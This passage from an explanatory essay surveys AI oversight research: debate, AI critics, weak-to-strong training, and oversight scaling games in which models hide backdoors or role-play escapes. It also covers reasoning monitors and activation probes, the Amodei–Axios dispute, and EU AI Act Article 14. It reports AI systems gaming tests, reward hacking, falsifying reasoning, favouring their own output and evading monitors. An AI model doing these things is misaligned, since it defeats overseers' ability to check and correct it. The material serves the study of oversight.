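Another method divides a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. A person could judge any step by reading a few pages. For about 5% of the books, the final summary was as good as the average human-written summary. Many of the others read like lists of events.

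Dividing the work is less effective when the important facts are spread over several parts. The summary of chapter 2 may leave out a detail that looks trivial until chapter 30 explains it. Each step then looks acceptable to the person judging it, but the result is wrong. The payment code raises the same problem, because someone who approves all 50 functions separately has not looked at any of the 1,225 pairs.

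### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and explained it with board games such as Go. To confirm directly that a move wins, a judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. But if two excellent players disagree about the move, they can play it out, and the judge only has to follow one game.

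Debate could also help show that nothing is wrong. Suppose one model argues that the payment code is safe, and the other replies that line 812 charges a customer twice if the connection drops. The judge can then check one line instead of 3,000. This works if faults are easier to point out than to defend, and if the second model can find them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

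These judges lacked information, but not necessarily the ability to understand it. A judge who can read the entire payment system but can't follow it has a different problem. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but that results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

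A wrong argument may also have so many steps that even the honest debater can't find the error. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined when debate still leads to the right answer despite such arguments. The 2026 paper uses a different method, which statistically calibrates an agent's caution as it works and provides a formal guarantee. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble old ones, which is least certain when an agent takes on unfamiliar work.

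### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in another model's work and describes them to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one that OpenAI trained to review computer code. On code with errors that a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The AI also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

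People can often confirm a bug once somebody has pointed it out, so a critic helps a reviewer who could not have found it. If the critic finds nothing, the code may be sound or the critic may have missed a bug, and a reviewer who needed the critic can't easily tell which.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

The last of these methods accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes, and hopes that the stronger model will not copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of a human supervisor. It labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap in performance the strong model recovered:

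gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers over the labels. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

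The method depends on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to learn. A strong model may still learn which flood plans are good if people misjudge them at random. But if people consistently prefer confident plans with clear numbers, the model may learn that preference instead.

Companies already use AI models to review code and commands. But Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using, in production, the kind of scalable oversight protocols that researchers have proposed.

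### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compared only a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to prevent misconduct, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Models played both roles against one another, and the researchers used the results to give each model two scores on the Elo scale from chess, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H):

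P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

With equal scores the Guard wins half the games. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one in 11.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was able enough to play at all, rise with general ability after that, and level off once the model played perfectly. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The four oversight games differed in who benefited more from greater ability:

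| Game | Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

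Debate has a much higher success rate than the others mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. At this gap, hearing the debate adds almost nothing to the judge's accuracy.

All four figures are estimates that assume the trends continue in a straight line. In the actual code games, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% presumably comes from extending the trend to stronger models. More capable models won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they were better at hiding a working fault from the Guard.

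#### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table already assume the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, people use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In the simplest case, where both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, the formula from Engels and colleagues becomes

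P(success) = [ 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400)) ]^n

D is the total gap in general ability and n is the number of steps. A is the Guard's head start, meaning how many points ahead the Guard would be if both sides had the same general ability. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Steps | Guard has an 800-point head start | Guard has no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
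| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | under 0.01% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps a lot at first when overseers have a large head start, but after about five steps the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit. When they have no head start, dividing the gap makes things worse, because each step is another game that the Guard will probably lose.

Developers would also have to repeat this for new generations of models. If each chain fails with probability p and developers need a new one every τ years, the time until a failure is as likely as not is

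t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

The best chain in the table fails about 12% of the time. With a new chain every year, the chance of having had no failure falls to half in about five and a half years. If the failure rate were 1%, that would take 69 years. The calculation treats each failure as independent and permanent. Some failures would presumably be recoverable, which would improve the outlook.

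The exact percentages are not reliable forecasts of real oversight. The models were misbehaving because the researchers told them to, rather than on their own, and people would often have found the hidden faults obvious. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than escaping. The dependence on a head start is more likely to carry over to real systems, because it follows from multiplying the probabilities.

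### Who checks the watcher?

If one AI oversees another, somebody has to check the overseer, and if a third AI does that, somebody has to check it too. People who think chains of AI overseers can work give two reasons. First, each overseer needs to judge a model only slightly stronger than itself, so no step requires a great deal of trust. Second, if several overseers make independent mistakes, another will probably catch a fault that one misses. If two overseers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both.

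The second reply is weaker if the watchers were trained on similar data, because they may miss the same faults. Suppose each watcher still misses 10% of faults, but 8% of all faults are of a kind no model with this training can detect. Two watchers together then miss just over 8%, and adding ten more would barely lower that figure.

Models do seem to share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Using a rival's model as the watcher should therefore help somewhat, but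 less than the 1% figure suggests.

Models also tend to favour their own work. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that models prefer their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after researchers allow for differences in quality. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall, but that their accuracy falls more on questions they would get wrong themselves, which is where a second opinion is most valuable.

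Epoch AI found a similar bias in realistic work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch judged to be better, so a difference in quality can't explain the preference. They may have preferred a familiar style. A company that let such a model choose between its own draft and an employee's could end up with the worse one. The tasks all came from one organisation, so it's unclear how common the problem is elsewhere.

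Some of this bias is avoidable. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* found that judges became more accurate when researchers altered the answers to make their authorship harder to recognise, although not every alteration worked. Hiding who wrote an answer does not help a judge catch a mistake it would have made itself.

The regress can end, because some checks require no judgement. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, and a coding agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its watcher thinks. People can also test an AI watcher with planted faults, as they can a human overseer, even if they couldn't do the watcher's job themselves. But the test covers only the kinds of fault people can think of, so a high score doesn't rule out the shared 8%.

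### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an overseer evidence about an action's purpose. If a coding agent writes that it can't repair the software and will change the tests instead, a programmer can see what is wrong without knowing how to make the repair. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can use this and other evidence to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

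Reading the agents' reasoning might have given early warning of the July attack on Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but the judgement suggests that the agents' intentions were readable.

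Written reasoning is not always a faithful record, though. Henry notes that METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the agents' transcripts it evaluated. In September, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A coding agent that once needed a page of notes to plan a change might now plan it without writing anything down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer*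 (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In September the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire says probes can detect this signal in real time, but it sells such tools and so has an interest in the result. Probes also find only the patterns researchers have trained them to recognise.

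*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method, developed at Anthropic, for turning activations into readable text. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about what the model was computing. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

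The descriptions have already helped people find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested even when it did not write this down. An overseer who read only its written reasoning would have missed this.

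The researchers also tested whether a description reflected something that affected the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, converted the new description back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's computation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, so the description captured part of the model's plan but probably not all of it.

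Some details in the descriptions are false. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. An overseer can therefore use the descriptions to decide what to investigate, but should not treat them as proof.

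Here too, the tool used for oversight needs checking. The part that writes the descriptions begins as a copy of the model under study, so the two could share blind spots. Its training also rewards reconstruction but does not directly reward truth. Anthropic's researchers reduced this risk by confirming their main findings with other methods, such as inspecting the training data. A person watching a live agent may not have time to do that.

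Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain its models completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could help within 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text underlie monitors the company now runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift of its own a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

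Even a perfect reading of a model's thoughts would do more to expose dishonesty than honest mistakes. It could show that the coding agent knew it was hiding a fault. But if a model sincerely believes that moving two districts inland is the best protection against floods, its activations would show only that it believes this, and the officials would still have to judge whether the plan is good.

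## Whether overseers know what to aim for

Even if the officials planning for floods could tell exactly how well each plan would work, they would still have to decide which outcome they wanted, and they could decide badly. They might know, for example, that a sea wall would save every house but destroy the beach that brings in most of the city's income, and that moving two districts inland would save more lives but break up neighbourhoods where families have lived for a century.

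### Know-how and know-what

Wiener thought that the ability to choose well between ends was scarcer than technical skill. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he wrote that newspapers had made much of American "know-how" since the atomic bomb, but he thought the country had far less "know-what", or knowledge of which purposes to pursue. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about the mechanism but hardly at all about the music. Caring so little about what a machine is for is harmless in a piano owner but would be alarming in someone who builds a system for launching missiles.

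Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* why better machines make know-what more important. He argued that people's weakness had so far protected them from much of their own folly, and that technology was removing this protection. He described a dinner where doctors discussed whether medicine might one day postpone death indefinitely. "Fight death" is a good rule for doctors while everybody dies anyway. But if nobody had to die, humanity could not survive keeping everyone alive, so doctors would have to decide for almost every patient whether to prolong life, a choice they had rarely faced before.

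He therefore told people not to expect a future in which machines let them rest from thinking, "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves would wait on them. Part of his reasoning is now out of date. He assumed that designers would have to foresee every step of an automatic process, whereas a person working by hand can plan a little way ahead and deal with difficulties as they arise. Today's coding agents can stop and ask. But a question such as "Should I keep the old customer records?" helps only if the person answering knows whether they want the records kept.

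### A ruler with an obedient machine

People can misuse a machine because they don't understand it, because they don't foresee what their orders will lead to, or because they want something that isn't worth having. These causes are easy to confuse because in each case the harm results from someone's orders.

Imagine a ruler who understands a machine because it carries out every order exactly and truthfully answers every question about how it works. The ruler wants the poor to eat and orders that nobody may sell a loaf for more than one coin. The machine enforces this in every shop. Bakers who can't cover their costs stop baking, and within a month there is no bread. The aim was good, but the ruler did not foresee the result. If the machine had also made accurate forecasts, the ruler would have asked it first, learned that the bakers would stop baking, and paid for the bread from the treasury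 instead.

Next, the ruler decides that the country should have one language instead of four, and asks the machine for a forecast. It predicts that in 40 years all citizens will understand one another, and most of them will be unable to read their great-grandparents' letters. The ruler reads this carefully and gives the order. If the order is a mistake, a better explanation or forecast won't correct it, because the ruler already knows what will happen and wants it.

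The language order could turn out to be a mistake in two ways. The ruler may regret it in old age, which would mean they lacked know-what by their own standards. Or the ruler may die content while millions of subjects consider the order a crime. In that case, it is less clear whether the ruler lacked wisdom or just had values that the subjects reject.

A machine's obedience makes bad aims more dangerous because it removes the people who might have objected. Without the machine, a ruler would need thousands of teachers, printers and police, some of whom would refuse, delay or complain. Wiener described a kind of master who is delighted to replace such people with a machine that will not offer even "a questioning glance", however doubtful his purposes. Slow human subordinates also let a ruler see early results and turn back, which is how people usually find out whether they want what they asked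 for.

Wiener suspected that some people hand decisions to machines to avoid responsibility for them. He compared this to castaways drawing lots to decide whom to eat, and to firing squads using blank cartridges. An overseer with this motive has a reason not to examine the machine's decisions closely.

### Whether human morality fits its tools

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that everyone shares the ruler's problem. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology is inadequate for the power that technology now gives people. For most of their history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Their moral feelings evolved to suit those conditions. People therefore care most about family and friends, are moved more by one identifiable victim than by statistics,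 and discount the distant future. They also feel less responsible for harm when many others contribute to it, as with climate change.

Their argument also depends on harm being easier than benefit. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A life is like a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place to stand but falls if one is removed. They call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A few states acquired the means to cause it in the mid-20th century, and they expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire them in the 21st, through biological weapons, AI or other technologies.

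The number of people matters a great deal. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral education is probably not enough, and that scientists should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological ways to make people more altruistic and fair. Such treatments would probably be a weak defence. If one halved everybody's chance of using the weapon, the annual risk would fall only from 63% to 39%. To reduce the risk to 1%, each person's chance would have to fall by a factor of about 100. Keeping the weapon out of most people's hands would reduce the risk without changing anyone's character.

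Getting people to start moral enhancement is also a problem. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that the moral deficiencies that create the need for enhancement would also defeat it. People who won't make sacrifices for strangers seem unlikely to take a drug that would make them do so. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu call their own proposal "cautious" and accept that social and cultural methods may matter more.

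The diagnosis could be right even if the remedy is poor, and it doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) argues that what matters in the end is whether a moral disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, whatever its origin.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raises a similar worry by comparing people with machine-learning systems. An image classifier may work well on photographs like those in its training data but fail on unusual ones, or on ones altered to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such failures. Those values formed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range people's judgments based on them may be close to random.

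The rule "one person, one vote" is a possible example. It works well when nobody can quickly create more people. If a technology let a citizen create a million copies of themselves, the rule would give that citizen control of most elections, and it isn't obvious what principle should replace it. People who had to choose a replacement within a week might accept the first one they heard.

An AI that faithfully serves its users could cause this kind of failure by accident. Dai suggests it might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent pleasures more addictive than video games. While sincerely helping someone work out what they want, it might also come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

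Deliberate manipulation would be harder to resist. A company training an AI to change people's values can measure success by checking whether the targets now hold the intended values. Someone training an AI to defend those people has no such measure, because it is hard to say where useful discussion ends and manipulation begins. The defender could block all outside messages, but that would also block the conversations through which people improve their views.

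People hold standards for how they form their values, which answers the objection that values can't malfunction because there is nothing else to compare them with. Most people would distrust a conviction they acquired only because they heard the arguments in a particular order or while exhausted. A stronger objection is that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it slowly. Explicit reasoning has helped them cope with conditions far from those in which their instincts evolved. This gives some protection, provided that they have time and that the arguments they meet don't come from a system searching for whatever persuades them. Dai's posts make a plausible case for the danger but contain no experiments, so they don't show how large it is.

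### What institutions and experience can add

Individuals rarely decide alone how to use dangerous tools. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. Institutions can also be wiser than their members. If each of 101 committee members is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time.

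But if each committee member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting makes a committee more reliable on familiar questions but less reliable on questions that mislead most people, and Dai expects novel situations to mislead most people. Wiener also doubted that organisations could escape the problem. He called bureaus, armies and corporations machines "of flesh and blood", and thought they would give people the right answers only if people asked the right questions.

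The history of smallpox is more encouraging, although Persson and Savulescu use it to show that doing harm is easier than doing good. They argue that a deliberate release at major airports could kill people faster than the World Health Organization's campaign of 1967 to 1977 could save them. But that campaign had to reach every country, and it succeeded during the Cold War without any change in people's moral psychology.

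People have also gone 81 years since Nagasaki without using a nuclear weapon in war. This is evidence against predictions of early disaster, but weaker evidence about the long run. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years would be 0.99^81, or about 44%, so the record is quite compatible with that risk. At the same rate, the chance of nuclear use within the next century would be 63%. The record does count against much higher risks, since at 3.6% a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be only 5%. Few governments have ever held these weapons, so the record provides little reassurance about tools that millions of people could use.

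Judgement can grow with use, too. Crompton (2014), in *Book Review*, quotes Persson and Savulescu's remark that people's moral competence "will largely die with them". But a bomb design passes easily to the next generation. Crompton answers that women's rights have advanced enormously since about 1850, and that moral competence grew as a result. Evidently, laws and customs can preserve moral progress after the people who fought for it have died. But this progress took several generations, while AI developers release new models within months.

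Learning from experience also requires surviving it. Wiener noted that there were no experts in atomic war, because nobody had lived through one in which both sides used the weapons. Overseers can learn to judge coding agents from thousands of small mistakes, but they can't learn this way about a decision that people make only once.

### Disagreement about values

Calls for more wisdom can hide a disagreement about what is good. Sotala's *Book review* (2012) praises Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* for explaining why international cooperation is difficult, but objects that they cite economic inequality as a moral failing without answering people who disagree. They also dismiss the idea of a moral right to privacy in four pages, so that governments can watch for terrorists. A reader who values privacy highly might conclude that the people who would abolish it are the ones who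 need moral enhancement.

Psychologists' definitions of wisdom have a similar difficulty. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares seven accounts. One requires a wise person to apply positive ethical values for the common good, another emphasises allowing for differences in people's values, and a third consists mostly of habits of reasoning, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Two people could therefore agree that rulers should be wise and still want opposite decisions about the four languages.

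Know-what is still a meaningful idea despite the disagreement. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* did not want £200 if it meant losing his son, and we can say he chose badly without a theory of the good. Claims that people lack wisdom are most secure when those people would agree after seeing the result. When they would not, somebody has to decide whose values count, which is a political question that greater intelligence may not answer.

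The question also arises for AI that does exactly what people want. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead.

### Asking AI for wisdom

If people lack judgement, AI might supply some. In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced a $25,000 competition for essays on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* defines wisdom roughly as thinking that avoids large-scale errors. A plan can be smart without being wise if each step follows cleverly from the last but the whole conflicts with its original goal. For example, a coding agent might make every test pass by ruining the tests. The competition drew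 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

Johnson and colleagues describe wisdom as a way of handling problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale or because the decision will change what the person wants. Wise people choose between rules of thumb by monitoring their own thinking. They notice what they don't know, look for other views and check whether a conclusion makes sense. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a wiser machine would need to do the same. They found AI models weak at this, often inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Those models are now old, but Epoch AI found that recent ones prefer their own drafts to better human work, which suggests that the weakness has not disappeared.

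Even if a machine were wise, people might not believe it. People who need its advice because their own judgement is poor must use that judgement to decide whether to trust it. Johnson and colleagues observe that when people can't assess what others tell them, the risk of exploitation undermines trust.

Cotton-Barratt defines philosophy as the attempt to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them, so people can't check philosophical advice against results as they can with technical advice. Following the advice may even distort their judgment of whether it was good. Suppose one machine makes its ruler wiser, while another slowly teaches its ruler to be pleased with whatever it recommends. Ten years later, both rulers will say they have never had better advice, so their reports won't show which machine advised well.

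People sometimes have good reason to defer to advice they can't fully check. Johnson and colleagues imagine Daphne, a leading cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows a patient's history better. Daphne can see why the colleague would know, but an adviser on ultimate ends has no comparable source of knowledge to point to.

AI can still help in ways that require less trust. It could point out that the ruler earlier ordered every school to teach songs that are in one of the languages about to disappear. The ruler can confirm this conflict without relying on the AI's values. Scalable oversight methods such as debate could extend this help, because a second AI might find a consideration that the first left out. This would probably help a ruler who has overlooked something more than one who has considered everything and still wants the wrong thing. Persuasive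 but mistaken arguments would still be a danger.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. The article noted that Amodei had also described many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and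 that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against such a transfer, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. He cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)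 notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting, which had covered Anthropic's response at length.

The two accounts conflict less than the exchange suggests. Amodei denied wanting people to surrender free will, the phrase in Axios's headline. The remarks Axios quoted concern particular kinds of decision, so someone could make them and also make Amodei's denial without contradiction. His statement about his own view doesn't settle what some employees believe.

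Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without a person's approval, so each has a commercial reason to describe its own position favourably.

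Supporters of handing decisions to machines often argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. This is a good argument where people agree on the goal and can count the results, as with driving, where passengers want to arrive alive and researchers can compare deaths per mile. It doesn't carry over to how an economy should distribute its wealth, because people disagree about what a good distribution would be, and counting results can't show that a machine has chosen the right one.

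Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful but hard to maintain. Suppose an AI system rules on 10,000 applications for housing aid a day, under a law that gives priority to "serious need" without defining it. Each ruling is a task, but together the rulings determine who counts as needy, using a definition that perhaps nobody voted on or even knows.

He also gave a reason for keeping people in charge that doesn't depend on their wisdom. Society, he wrote, should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". On this view, people may reasonably refuse a better ruler because they want to govern themselves, and a machine's superior judgement would not be enough to overrule them. Amodei said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI outside government too, including its use to build more powerful AI without adequate human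 supervision, since its abilities could then advance faster than people can control or adapt to them.

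## Whether autonomy should be limited to what people can oversee

People who can't supervise everything a machine does on its own can let it do less. Under the principle of limited autonomy, a system should have no more autonomy than its overseers can supervise. People have to apply this separately to how long the system runs, what it may use and how often it needs approval. They should not loosen any of these limits beyond the point where the overseers have shown they can keep the risk of serious harm acceptably low.

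The principle doesn't require anyone to watch every action. Suppose a company's coding agents make 10,000 runs a year and attempt something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000, or ten times a year. If overseers catch 14% of these attempts, roughly the share that Claude Code's testers caught, between eight and nine succeed. To get that below one a year, the company could find overseers who catch more than 90%. It could also remove permissions until the agents can do serious harm in only one run out of 20,000, and would then expect one harmful run every two years even if the overseers caught nothing.

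People who want to limit autonomy often have different policies in mind:

- A **ban on full autonomy** forbids systems that set their own goals without human oversight, and permits everything else.
- A **duty to provide an overseer** allows any amount of autonomy, as long as a suitable person is responsible for watching.
- A **limit tied to proven oversight** gives a system few permissions at first and adds more as its overseers pass tests.

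The ban probably doesn't affect a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight, since the programmer chose the goal. A programmer asleep with a phone by the bed would satisfy a weak version of the duty. Only the limit depends on whether the programmer would wake up and stop the agent in time. The company could test this by planting 50 dangerous actions in test runs. Even if its overseers caught all 50, this would show with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 6% of such actions, so proving that oversight is good takes a lot of testing.

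### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires in Article 14 that "high-risk" systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and systems meant for use in eight listed areas. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under employment.

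Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The provider, usually the developer, can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

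| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it has begun to reject everyone from one college |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low rank can make a good application look worse |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a position in the ranking |
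| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Interview somebody it rejected |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Stop it before it sends out rejection letters |

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

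The list in paragraph 4 covers much of what an overseer needs, but it doesn't mention time. A recruiter could have a stop button, training and a clear display, and still have only ten seconds for each applicant. Paragraph 1 may fill this gap by requiring effective oversight, since oversight that leaves no time to think is hardly effective. If authorities read that requirement strictly, nobody could sell a system for high-risk use unless people could effectively oversee it, which would come close to the principle of limited autonomy.

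Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as effective oversight. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that providers mostly assess their own compliance, without needing a regulator's approval before selling a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. An experiment is needed to learn whether people press a stop button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

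#### When it applies, and to what

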